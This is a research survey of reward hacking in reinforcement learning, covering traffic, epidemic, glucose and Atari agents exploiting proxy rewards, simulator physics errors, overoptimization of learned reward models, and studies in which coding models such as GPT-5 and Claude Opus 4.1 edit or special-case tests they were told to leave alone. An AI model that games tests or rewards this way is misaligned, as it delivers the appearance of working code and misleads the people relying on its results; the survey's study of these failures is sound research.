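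At these prices, one avoided emergency visit pays for about 4,200 units of insulin. A treatment that lowers the chance of a visit by one percentage point saves $13.50 on average, which buys 42 units. If the treatment uses more than 42 extra units, the patient spends more overall.

This is the most debatable of the five falls. The larger networks made the patient safer, as the proxy was meant to do, and a patient whose insurer pays for the insulin would prefer the larger networks' treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two rewards when they reused the environment, making patient health the true reward and the monetary cost of insulin the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also treat cost as the proxy. Both groups' results with this simulator therefore concern a different flaw and can't confirm or refute Pan and colleagues' result.

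### Rewards that larger networks did not exploit

On four of the nine proxies, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. Three of these were misweighted: the traffic proxy penalizes acceleration too little, the COVID proxy penalizes health cost too little, and the Riverraid proxy gives smooth movement too little weight.

The fourth is the more surprising, because its proxy looks badly wrong. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane in Riverraid for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. The plane earns points for destroying enemies, which the shooting penalty discourages, but also for passing checkpoints. Larger networks steered better, so they shot less, survived much longer and passed more checkpoints. Greater capability therefore raised both rewards, though a designer who had compared only the two formulas would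 probably have rejected the proxy.

However, some Riverraid agents found an exploit. A bug in the simulator can halt the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. A stationary plane never crashes and has no need to shoot, so it collects a high proxy reward, but it presumably scores few points because it passes no checkpoints. Overall, the true reward didn't fall as networks grew, so the pair still counts as a negative result, and a developer who looked only at that trend would have missed the bug.

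An overall trend can also hide failures in individual traffic policies. To create test data for anomaly detectors, one of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to their true reward. Excluding the ambiguous ones, 7 of 23 policies trained on the mean-velocity proxy were problematic. For the two misweighted traffic proxies, 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies were problematic, even though the true reward fell with network size on only one of these proxies. These findings are compatible because the labels compare each policy with others trained for the same task, and poor policies can occur at any network size without producing a downward trend.

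The negative results also cover only the network sizes that Pan and colleagues tested, not other ways of making agents more capable. On the misweighted Riverraid proxy, for instance, longer training did eventually lower the true reward.

### Why a positive correlation did not prevent hacking

Pan and colleagues tested whether the proxies that failed were so poor that a simple check would have exposed them, by measuring how closely each proxy followed its true reward. For a given network size, they took two checkpoints, or saved copies of the policy. The early checkpoint came from the first 1 percent of training, and the trained checkpoint was the one with the highest proxy reward. They ran 30 rollouts and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two rewards, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship and −1 if one falls in proportion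 as the other rises.

Most of the correlations were strongly positive. They were lower at the trained checkpoint than at the early one but still high, and reward hacking still occurred. The only negative correlation was for the on-ramp task with mean velocity as the proxy. The correlations were somewhat informative, since hacking was worst where the correlation was negative and absent in the examples where it was very high. Between those extremes, a positive correlation did not show that a proxy was safe.

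One reason is that the correlation is measured across rollouts of the same policy, whereas training chooses between policies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merging policy has three rollouts with mean speeds of 17, 18 and 19 m/s and mean trip times of 58, 56 and 54 s, because traffic is lighter on some days than on others. A stopping policy has three rollouts with mean speeds of 18, 19 and 20 m/s and mean trip times of 78, 76 and 74 s. Within each policy, trips get shorter as speed rises, so the correlation between speed and the true reward, which is trip time with a minus sign, is exactly 1. But switching from merging to stopping raises the mean speed by 1 m/s and lengthens the mean trip by 20 s. Across all six rollouts, the correlation is −0.38. A designer could calculate that correlation only with rollouts of the stopping policy, which a weak agent might never produce.

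A correlation from 30 rollouts is also imprecise. If the measured value is 0.5, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much a correlation can guarantee. They measure it over the states and actions of the base policy and call it r. If a new policy visits only states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

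Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in units of that policy's standard deviation for each reward. The χ² divergence measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions, and it becomes very large when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely does.

Suppose r is 0.8, which most designers would consider good. A new policy spends half its time in a situation that takes up 1 percent of the base policy's time, and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is then 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 − 1 = 24.3, and the square root in the formula is 2.95. The formula therefore rules out a fall in the true reward only if the proxy reward has risen by at least 2.95 standard deviations. The divergence is far larger for a car that waits on a ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do, so the guarantee is of little use in that case. The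 formula gives only a lower limit, so the true reward may still rise, as it did for the better pilots in Riverraid.

### Later uses of the environments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments with five seeds each. They compared a base policy that imitates ordinary behaviour, a policy trained on the proxy without safeguards, and a policy trained directly on the true reward. The table shows the median true reward for each, where values closer to zero are better.

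| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose, with cost as the proxy (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In all three environments, training on the proxy made the true reward much worse than the base policy's, which meets the stricter criterion for reward hacking. Policies trained on the true reward outperformed the base policy in every case, which suggests that the failures came from the proxy reward rather than a lack of ability. The policies in these three environments also started as copies of the base policy, so the traffic policies drove roughly as people do before training led them to block the ramp.

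These results confirm that the traffic and pandemic exploits exist, but not that larger networks are more likely to find them, because Laidlaw and colleagues used only one network size per environment. Their traffic policy had four layers of 512 units. If it had the same 50 inputs and 10 outputs as the four-unit network, it had about 820,000 parameters, more than 3,000 times as many. They wanted to test ways of preventing hacking, so they chose their training settings mainly to ensure that it would occur without a safeguard. Their experiments therefore can't show how often hacking would occur under settings chosen for other reasons.

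Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same three environments, with three seeds, to test their method for repairing rewards. In one experiment they trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repairs. The true reward stayed the same or improved in traffic and the pandemic task, but eventually deteriorated in the glucose task. The glucose repair worked only for the amount of training used to make it, which is a reason to test repaired rewards with stronger agents too.

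Liu and colleagues, again using five seeds, trained policies to do well under the worst true reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. To evaluate the traffic and pandemic policies, they drew 1,000 true rewards at random for each level of correlation, rather than relying on one, and reported the average and spread of each policy's results. Each reward was a weighted sum of features such as infections and political cost. This method would also help with the disputed cases above. For example, evaluating small and large COVID networks this way would show whether the larger ones do worse under most plausible weights or only when political cost counts heavily.

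None of these three studies varied network size in its main experiments, and a brief search found no study that repeated Pan and colleagues' sweep. So the evidence that larger networks hack these rewards more still comes from one study. Repeating the sweep should not take much compute or work, because the networks are small and both Laidlaw and colleagues and Liu and colleagues have published their code.

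## Simulated control tasks: finer actions, better observations and longer training

Since a larger network doesn't always make a more capable agent, Pan and colleagues checked their results by varying three other capabilities. They ran each check in only one environment with one proxy. The true reward fell in all three checks, but in two the proxy reward barely changed.

| Capability | Environment | What changed | Proxy reward | True reward |
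|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action resolution | Traffic | Smaller steps between possible accelerations | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Observation fidelity | COVID | More random testing of the population | Similar | Fell slightly |
| Training length | Riverraid | More training steps | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |

With nine proxies and three capabilities, 27 such experiments were possible. Pan and colleagues reported three, so their results show that each capability can matter, but not how often it does.

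### Finer actions in traffic

Pan and colleagues rounded the traffic policy's chosen accelerations to the nearest multiple of a step size and kept the network size fixed. As the step size decreased, the policies earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward.

The true reward could fall with finer steps even if the policy learns no new strategy. In the traffic tasks it penalizes acceleration, so coarse rounding could raise it by suppressing small, jerky corrections. For example, an output of 0.2 m/s² rounds to zero with a step of 0.5, so the car keeps its speed, but the same output makes the car speed up with a step of 0.1. A designer could check this by taking a policy trained with coarse steps and running it with fine ones, without further training. If the true reward drops, rounding explains the drop, because the policy has learned nothing new.

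### More testing in an epidemic

The COVID policy has to estimate the infection rate from random tests. If 1 percent of people are infected, a hundred tests find one case on average, give or take one, so the policy can hardly distinguish a rate of 1 percent from 2 percent. Ten thousand tests find 100 cases on average, give or take ten, which is easy to distinguish from the 200 expected at 2 percent.

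Pan and colleagues raised the testing rate for the proxy that omits political cost. Better-informed policies may have tightened the rules before much illness was visible, as the larger networks did, but Pan and colleagues don't describe any rollouts from this check. This is the weakest of the three results because the fall was small and its importance depends on how much political cost should count.

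One advantage of the design is that more tests make the policy's inputs more accurate without adding to their number, whereas a sharper camera would also change the network. Doubling the width and height of an 84 by 84 image raises the number of pixels from 7,056 to 28,224. If the first layer has 256 units, each connected to every pixel, it grows from 1.8 to 7.2 million connections. Extra detail can also slow learning, because the policy has to learn which details matter. An experimenter can at least keep the networks the same size by giving every agent the large image and blurring it for the weaker ones.

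Sometimes detailed observations create the exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent learning to play Pokémon Red that earned reward for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. It stayed in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing slightly new screens. They argue that an agent that observed only whether flowers were present would not have done this. But the reward was also computed from the pixels, so it would have had to use the coarser description too. No independent experiment seems to have varied sensor noise alone while tracking both a proxy and a true reward.

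### Longer training in Riverraid

In the third check, the true reward favoured a plane that survived for as many frames as possible while moving smoothly, but the proxy penalized jerky movement too little. Training improved both rewards at first, but later the true reward fell as the proxy reward kept rising.

This is almost certainly the misweighted Riverraid pair on which larger networks caused no fall. It is the only one of the nine pairs that concerns smooth movement, although Pan and colleagues describe the rest of its true reward as scoring points in one place and staying alive in another. If it is the same pair, a designer who had tried only larger networks would have approved a reward that longer training showed was flawed. The runs in the network experiment may have ended before the turning point.

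Training length is also the capability that takes the least compute to test, because a long run includes all the shorter ones. The designer saves copies of the policy during training and measures the true reward of each. This works as long as the learning rate doesn't depend on the planned length of the run.

A long run can also fail because the agent finds an exploit by chance late in training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an experiment with Reacher, in which a simulated robotic arm moves its tip to a target. The experimenters added a bonus of 50 points for keeping the tip inside a small fixed region for 15 consecutive steps. Random movement hardly ever earns this bonus, but the agent consistently found it once an episode placed the target inside the region, because reaching for the target then kept the tip there.

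If the target fell inside the region in one episode out of 500, a run of 100 episodes would have an 18 percent chance of including such an episode, a run of 500 a 63 percent chance and a run of 2,000 a 98 percent chance. Four runs of 500 episodes would together have the same 98 percent chance, so extra seeds can replace extra training when discovery depends on luck, but not when the policy needs long practice before the exploit increases its reward.

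### When the proxy reward stays flat

In the on-ramp task, the proxy reward rose quickly at the network size where cars stopped merging, so a developer who watched only the proxy might have asked why. There was no such hint in the traffic and COVID checks, where the training curves of coarse and fine policies ended at about the same score.

This can happen when the proxy does not measure what distinguishes two policies. For example, a city might be able to impose four weeks of strict rules either at the start or in the middle of an outbreak, with the same number of infections either way. A proxy made up of infections and average strictness gives both plans the same score, even if people resent the early rules far more. Any tiny advantage on the proxy can then make the agent switch from one plan to the other.

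The flat proxy reward also makes it harder to call the result reward hacking, which involves gaining proxy reward. The policy with finer actions earned almost no more proxy reward than the policy with coarse actions, so by that measure it was no more capable. An experimenter could test whether finer actions add useful ability by training agents directly on the true reward at each action resolution. If those agents improve with finer actions, then the actions do add useful ability, and training on the proxy led the policy to misuse it.

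A developer who cannot measure the true reward could look for changes in behaviour. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compare a suspect policy's choice of actions with that of a trusted policy, and tested them on policies of different network sizes. On the COVID policies, a detector based on the average difference over a rollout gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one only 45 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A detector based on how much the difference varied during the rollout did so 88 percent of the time. But detectors based on variation did worse than those based on the average on three of the four traffic tasks, so a developer would not know in advance which kind to trust.

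### Finer control does not always make a stronger agent

Pan and colleagues motivated their traffic check with the example of a car that corrects its course every millisecond instead of every second. But their rounding changed the size of the corrections, not their timing. Earlier researchers varied the timing and found that deciding more often can help or hurt.

*Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that more frequent decisions give an agent a larger set of policies, but the agent then needs more experience to learn a good one. This is partly because agents discover new behaviour by adding random variation to their actions, and variation that changes too quickly cancels itself out. In *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning strategies of Flow Control through a multi-environment approach* (2019), a network learned to control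 the swirling wake behind an obstacle when it chose a new action about ten times per natural cycle of the wake. With 200 choices per cycle it failed, because each random action ended before the flow could respond. The average effect of twenty independent random pushes is about 4.5 times smaller than that of a single push held for the same time. The network also failed with one choice per cycle, because it reacted too slowly.

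The best frequency also depends on the task. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt et al., 2021) reports that on many Atari games agents learn substantially better policies when they repeat each action, in some cases for as many as 180 frames, or three seconds of play. Repetition makes the agent slower to react but leaves it fewer decisions to learn. Among the simulated robots in *Learning to Locomote* (2020), Walker and Hopper did best with a new decision at every step, while HalfCheetah was not very sensitive to the choice.

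These studies measured how well agents learned, not whether they hacked a reward, but they suggest that an agent with finer control may find no exploit simply because it learned badly. One remedy is to start it with a copy of the trained coarse policy, repeating each action, so that it can initially do everything the weaker agent could. Finer timing can also add abilities an exploit might require. *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016) notes that agents that decide more often produce more action sequences requiring superhuman reflexes.

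### Exploiting errors in the simulated physics

A simulator advances in small time steps, and agents can earn reward from the errors this causes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects early cases from evolutionary algorithms, which breed the highest-scoring designs. In one, from the 1990s, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures to swim. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

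Faster movement can gain an agent more energy from simulation error. For example, a limb swinging on a frictionless spring should have constant energy, but Euler's method multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²h² at every step, where ω is the angular frequency of the swing and h is the length of the step. With ω = 10 per second and h = 0.01 s, the energy grows 2.7-fold every second. At twice that frequency, it grows 50-fold every second. An agent that can only move slowly would gain little from the error and might never reveal it.

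Shortening the time step to 0.001 s reduces the growth at the original frequency to 11 percent per second. A more precise simulation therefore weakens this exploit, but the agent gains more from it when it can move faster. An experimenter who shortens the time step and lets the agent act at every step changes both the precision and the agent's speed, and may wrongly conclude that finer control is harmless.

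Agents can sometimes influence the simulator's precision themselves. Lehman and colleagues also describe soft robots evolved in a simulator that saved computation by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed those cells back out with a force that moved the robots along.

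No time step is safe everywhere. In a robot gripping task, *Comparing Popular Simulation Environments in the Scope of Robotics and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports valid results with steps of up to 48 ms in the simulator Webots, but only with 1 ms steps in Gazebo. The developers of the control tasks in *dm_control* (2020) therefore ran several kinds of learning agent on every task and revised the designs until they considered the physics stable and not exploitable. This method uses learning agents to test the environment instead of the reward, and its result also holds only for agents about as capable as the ones used. For example, in a later case that Dharna and colleagues recount, agents playing hide-and-seek removed a ramp from the game by pushing it through a wall. They had to push it into a corner at just the right angle, which an agent with coarser actions might have missed.

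Current robot simulators still make such errors. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a can a robot had correctly placed in a basket shot out at 22 m/s within a single 4 ms physics step, because the physics engine had wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket wall. One robot model failed 44 times on five such container tasks, and 40 of those failures included an error of this kind. The policy mostly lost reward through these errors, so this isn't reward hacking, but the paper's diagnostic method would work for exploits as well. It replays the recorded actions exactly and changes one setting of the physics engine. If an exploit no longer earns reward in such a replay while a legitimate rollout still succeeds, the fault is probably in the physics, and a new reward function won't fix it.

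### Language agents that can read or edit their tests

For a language model that writes code, the closest equivalents of better observations and a wider range of actions are permission to read the tests and to change them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. A program can pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate measures cheating.

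Among bug-fixing tasks from real software, GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of those with directly contradictory tests when it could read and edit the tests, and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on about 50 percent. Hiding the tests cut cheating to near zero for the models in this comparison but also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored those scores and reduced cheating most for models like Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. With read-only access, models could still write code that recognized a particular test, or objects that counted as equal to anything.

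The near-zero rate with hidden tests is partly due to the design, because a model that can't see a false expected answer is unlikely to match it, even if it is inclined to cheat. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted failed attempts at shortcuts as well as successful ones. When the small model Qwen3-8B could edit its tests, 98 percent of the attempts they labelled as shortcuts in their evaluation set involved changing the tests.

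As in the control tasks, a model with more access can still do everything it could do with less, but the comparison fails in other respects. A higher COVID testing rate gives the policy more information about the epidemic, while a visible test file shows a model how it is scored. A closer parallel, also among Dharna and colleagues' cases, is a controller that Ha and Schmidhuber trained in a learned imitation of the game Doom. The controller could read the imitation's internal state, and it learned to move so that the monsters never fired. Editing a test goes further because it changes the proxy itself, as if the traffic policy could reset the speed sensors. The cheating rates also come from models that received no training on the tests in question, so they show which exploits access makes possible, but not which ones a model would learn if training rewarded them.

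Zhong and colleagues also varied how many submissions the models could make and whether they had tools such as a text editor. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on the original bug-fixing tasks from 80 to 83 percent and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33 to 38 percent. Adding tools raised both honest performance and cheating on the bug-fixing tasks. On shorter programming problems, most models cheated more with the tools even when they solved fewer of the original problems. Zhong and colleagues suspect that developers mostly train these models with tools, which would make the models more inclined to cheat when they have them. If so, some of the extra cheating comes from habits learned in earlier training rather than from greater capability.

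## Learned reward models: larger policies and harder optimization

In the control tasks, designers wrote the proxy reward as a formula. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models often learn the reward from people's choices between pairs of answers to the same question. A second language model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and training then adjusts the policy to earn high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers don't choose the errors in a learned proxy and can't list them in advance, so experiments are the main way to find out how much optimization it withstands.

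### A reward model in place of people

To find where the true reward starts to fall, an experimenter needs many judgments of answers, including the odd ones that heavily optimized policies give. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judges by using the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They could then compute the true reward of any answer at any point in training.

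The policies were GPT-3 models that had first learned to imitate human-written answers. Most of the experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured true reward in standard deviations of the gold score.

The design captures the proxy's errors in copying the gold model, but not the gold model's errors in predicting human judgment. The two models also share an architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may correlate more with one another than with human judgment. A proxy could therefore fail sooner with real people than it did in this experiment.

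### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one. For an answer y, let π₀(y) be its probability under the starting policy and π(y) its probability under the optimized one. Then

KL = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the average is over answers that the optimized policy gives and log is the natural logarithm. If a policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave one time in ten, the KL is log 10, or 2.3.

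They optimized against each proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone, but the answers it selects still follow a different distribution from the original ones. Its divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. Best-of-n makes that answer n·u^(n−1) times as likely as it was under the starting policy. The KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

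The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence for policies with a limited number of possible answers, where the exact value levels off as n grows. With ten equally likely answers, for example, the exact value cannot exceed 2.3, while the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. Long answers to open questions rarely repeat exactly, so the formula should be close for them.

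### The two fitted curves

With d as the square root of the KL, two curves fitted the true reward R well:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, α is how fast the true reward rises at first, and β is how strongly further optimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the forms by trial rather than deriving them from a theory, and they note that the second curve can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

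The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the true reward is α²/(4β). If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL of 4 and corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

| n | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

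The reward falls back to that of the starting policy at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers per question.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and falls more slowly than the best-of-n curve. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a KL of 7.4 and the true reward returns to zero only at a KL of 55. Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL than best-of-n in the experiments, to reach its peak and to fall from it. KL is therefore not a comparable measure of optimization across methods. A policy can also raise its KL by changing its wording in ways that affect neither the true reward nor the proxy reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

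### A prediction up to 60,000 answers

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6), before collecting any data beyond that. The curve still fitted when they drew up to 60,000 answers (a KL of about 10), so this was a true advance prediction. In the worked example, somebody who stopped at n = 1,000 would have seen the true reward fall only 0.04 from its peak, but could have used the curve to forecast a loss of 0.27 at n = 60,000.

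This success covered only an increase in the amount of search, with the policy, proxy and method unchanged. For reinforcement learning, they tested extrapolation from low to high KL, but only after choosing the curve. They also found no satisfactory curve for the proxy reward, which grew faster at high KL than their fits predicted.

The curve averages over many questions, and the results for a single question can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score almost four times as high but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

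### How the proxy sets the peak

As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all reward model sizes and vary only β. The peak there lies at log d = α/β − 1, so it moves to a larger d as the reward model grows.

More training data for the proxy also helped, but they found no equally simple law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in September 2026, using newer models. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average true reward achieved at any n up to 8,192.

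That peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 raises the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the labels contained no noise. With the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fit about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its steeply diminishing returns.

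In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data allows only about 2.3 more nats. They kept the policy at 4 billion parameters and simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting its answers, so their law doesn't cover larger policies.

### Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and the true reward of both peaked at almost the same KL. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from training. The gap between proxy and true reward, which indicates how far a policy has exploited the proxy, was nearly the same for both. Gao and colleagues had broadly expected the larger policy to peak sooner and fall further, as it should if greater capability led to more reward hacking.

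A second experiment gave similar results with a proxy of 3 billion parameters, which was larger than one policy and smaller than the other. This matters because the first proxy was a hundred times smaller than even the small policy, so the difference in size between the policies may not have mattered. The larger policy also didn't move faster. It had a lower KL after the same number of training steps.

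Gao and colleagues offer a hypothesis that treats RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward determining how much to raise or lower the odds of each answer. If the proxy overrates padded answers enough to multiply their odds by ten, it does so for both the smaller and the larger policy, which differ only in how often they padded their answers to begin with. Under this hypothesis, the larger policy has a better prior because it imitates the human-written answers more accurately, but the proxy distorts both priors in the same way.

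This may also explain why the result differs from the traffic task, where larger networks stopped merging and smaller ones did not. The traffic policies had to discover their behaviour during training. A language model starts out able to write almost any text, so extra parameters may add little to the answers that optimization can choose from. The argument is weaker for exploits that take skill, such as a convincing false proof, because a small model might almost never write one.

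The main caveat is that two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, can't establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues describe their exploration as brief. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the fitted laws may break down, perhaps through phase changes, once models can do so. Current models are far more capable than those GPT-3 models, so this warning matters more now than it did in 2022.

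### Searching harder with the planned policy

Best-of-60,000 sampling and a policy five times as large both optimize a proxy harder, but they expose different flaws. Best-of-n only finds answers that the planned policy already gives occasionally. If that policy writes a certain exploit once in 100,000 answers, a thousand draws have a 1 percent chance of including it, and 60,000 draws have a 45 percent chance. If a larger policy writes the same exploit once in a thousand answers, a thousand draws from it have a 63 percent chance. No practical number of draws from the planned policy will find an exploit that needs a skill the policy lacks.

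This limitation is partly an advantage for a developer who wants to know about the planned policy. That policy can produce every exploit the search finds, so the developer does not have to establish whether a stronger agent's exploits carry over to it. The developer also does not need a stronger model, and can compute the results for every smaller n from one large batch of scored answers.

Reinforcement learning can still find answers that best-of-n sampling misses. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy because its KL divergence from that policy grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Each update starts from the policy produced by the last one, so an answer that was once extremely rare can become common in stages. Even if a best-of-n test finds no reward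 hacking, a long training run will therefore explore further from the starting policy than the test did.

### When the policy is its own reward model

Some training methods have no separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods, the policy learns from pairs of answers, and its implicit reward for an answer is the logarithm of how much more likely it has made that answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three such methods, with seven settings for how far the policy could move from its starting point, and measured how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

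Quality again rose and then fell as the KL grew. Most of the 6.9B runs that were tracked closely during training did best within the first quarter of the data. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in d, the general form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. These results therefore support a rise and fall in quality as d increases, but they don't favor either formula.

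Under the same settings, the smallest model, with 1B parameters, moved much further from its starting point than the larger two and began to deteriorate almost at once. The 6.9B model was less prone to deteriorate, and with one of the three methods it showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues also found that an answer's length explained far more of the variation in the implicit reward in the 1B model than in the larger two. They suspect that a model with little capacity falls back on simple features of good summaries, such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the decline, so length was not the only problem.

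A developer using such a method would have gotten a better warning from the weak model, at least of the bias towards length. But the experiment can't show what happens when a more capable policy optimizes a fixed reward, because the policy and the implicit reward are the same network and both improved as it grew. The result resembles Gao's finding that larger reward models withstand more optimization at least as much as it contradicts Gao's finding about policy size.

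### Later policy-size sweeps

Sweeps published since 2022 only partly support the two-size result. Larger policies still gain less over a much wider range of sizes. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters with a fixed 32B reward model, and the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 to 1.9 percent as policy size increased. They did not measure the KL at which performance peaked or how far it fell afterwards. A smaller gain alone is weak evidence of reward hacking, since a policy that already solves most of the problems has less to learn.

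*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the clearest support for the view that reward hacking doesn't depend on policy size. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model checks which of them an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions with a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which a policy had newly earned credit and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. For all three policies, this share started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points. A better checker made far more difference than policy size. With GPT-OSS-120B, the 7B policy's share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. However, the share doesn't measure how much true reward a policy loses, so that loss could still differ between policy sizes.

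*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used smaller models but varied the judge as well as the policy. Policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters trained on school mathematics problems, and a judge without access to a reference solution rewarded the answers it marked correct. Wang tracked how often the judge accepted wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is the rate before training and 1 means it accepts them all. The table gives the onset, defined here as the step at which this measure first stayed at 0.3 or above, and the measure's average over steps 101 to 150.

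| Judge | Onset, 0.5B policy | Onset, 1.5B policy | Later level, 0.5B policy | Later level, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14 | 17 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17 | 23 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 | 45 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19 | 34 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

With three of the four judges, the larger policy took longer to reach the threshold of 0.3. One possible reason is that it began with 61 percent of held-out problems right, against 33 percent for the smaller policy, so it had fewer wrong answers for the judge to reward. But the order depends on the threshold. With the 7B judge, the larger policy reached 0.5 in 90 steps, while the smaller one took 192. The measure settled just below 0.5 with this judge, so small differences between runs can greatly shift the onset. Each combination of policy and judge had only two to four seeds. The final level of hacking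 was more clearly related to the quality of the judge than to the size of the policy.

The strongest evidence against size independence comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories, and a 4B judge chose the better of two stories at each step. A 32B gold model, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the true reward. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, the 8B policy's true reward peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy's around step 320. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460-step run. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B policy's gold rating dropped from 803 to 501, while its rating by the judge it trained on kept rising. The ratings are Elo scores, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

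The pattern disappeared with a judge of the same size that gave a verdict without reasoning first. Larger policies earned higher gold ratings, and the 8B policy peaked at step 450. Yet the judge that reasoned first was more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. A developer who chose the more accurate judge and tested it only with a small policy could have missed the early decline.

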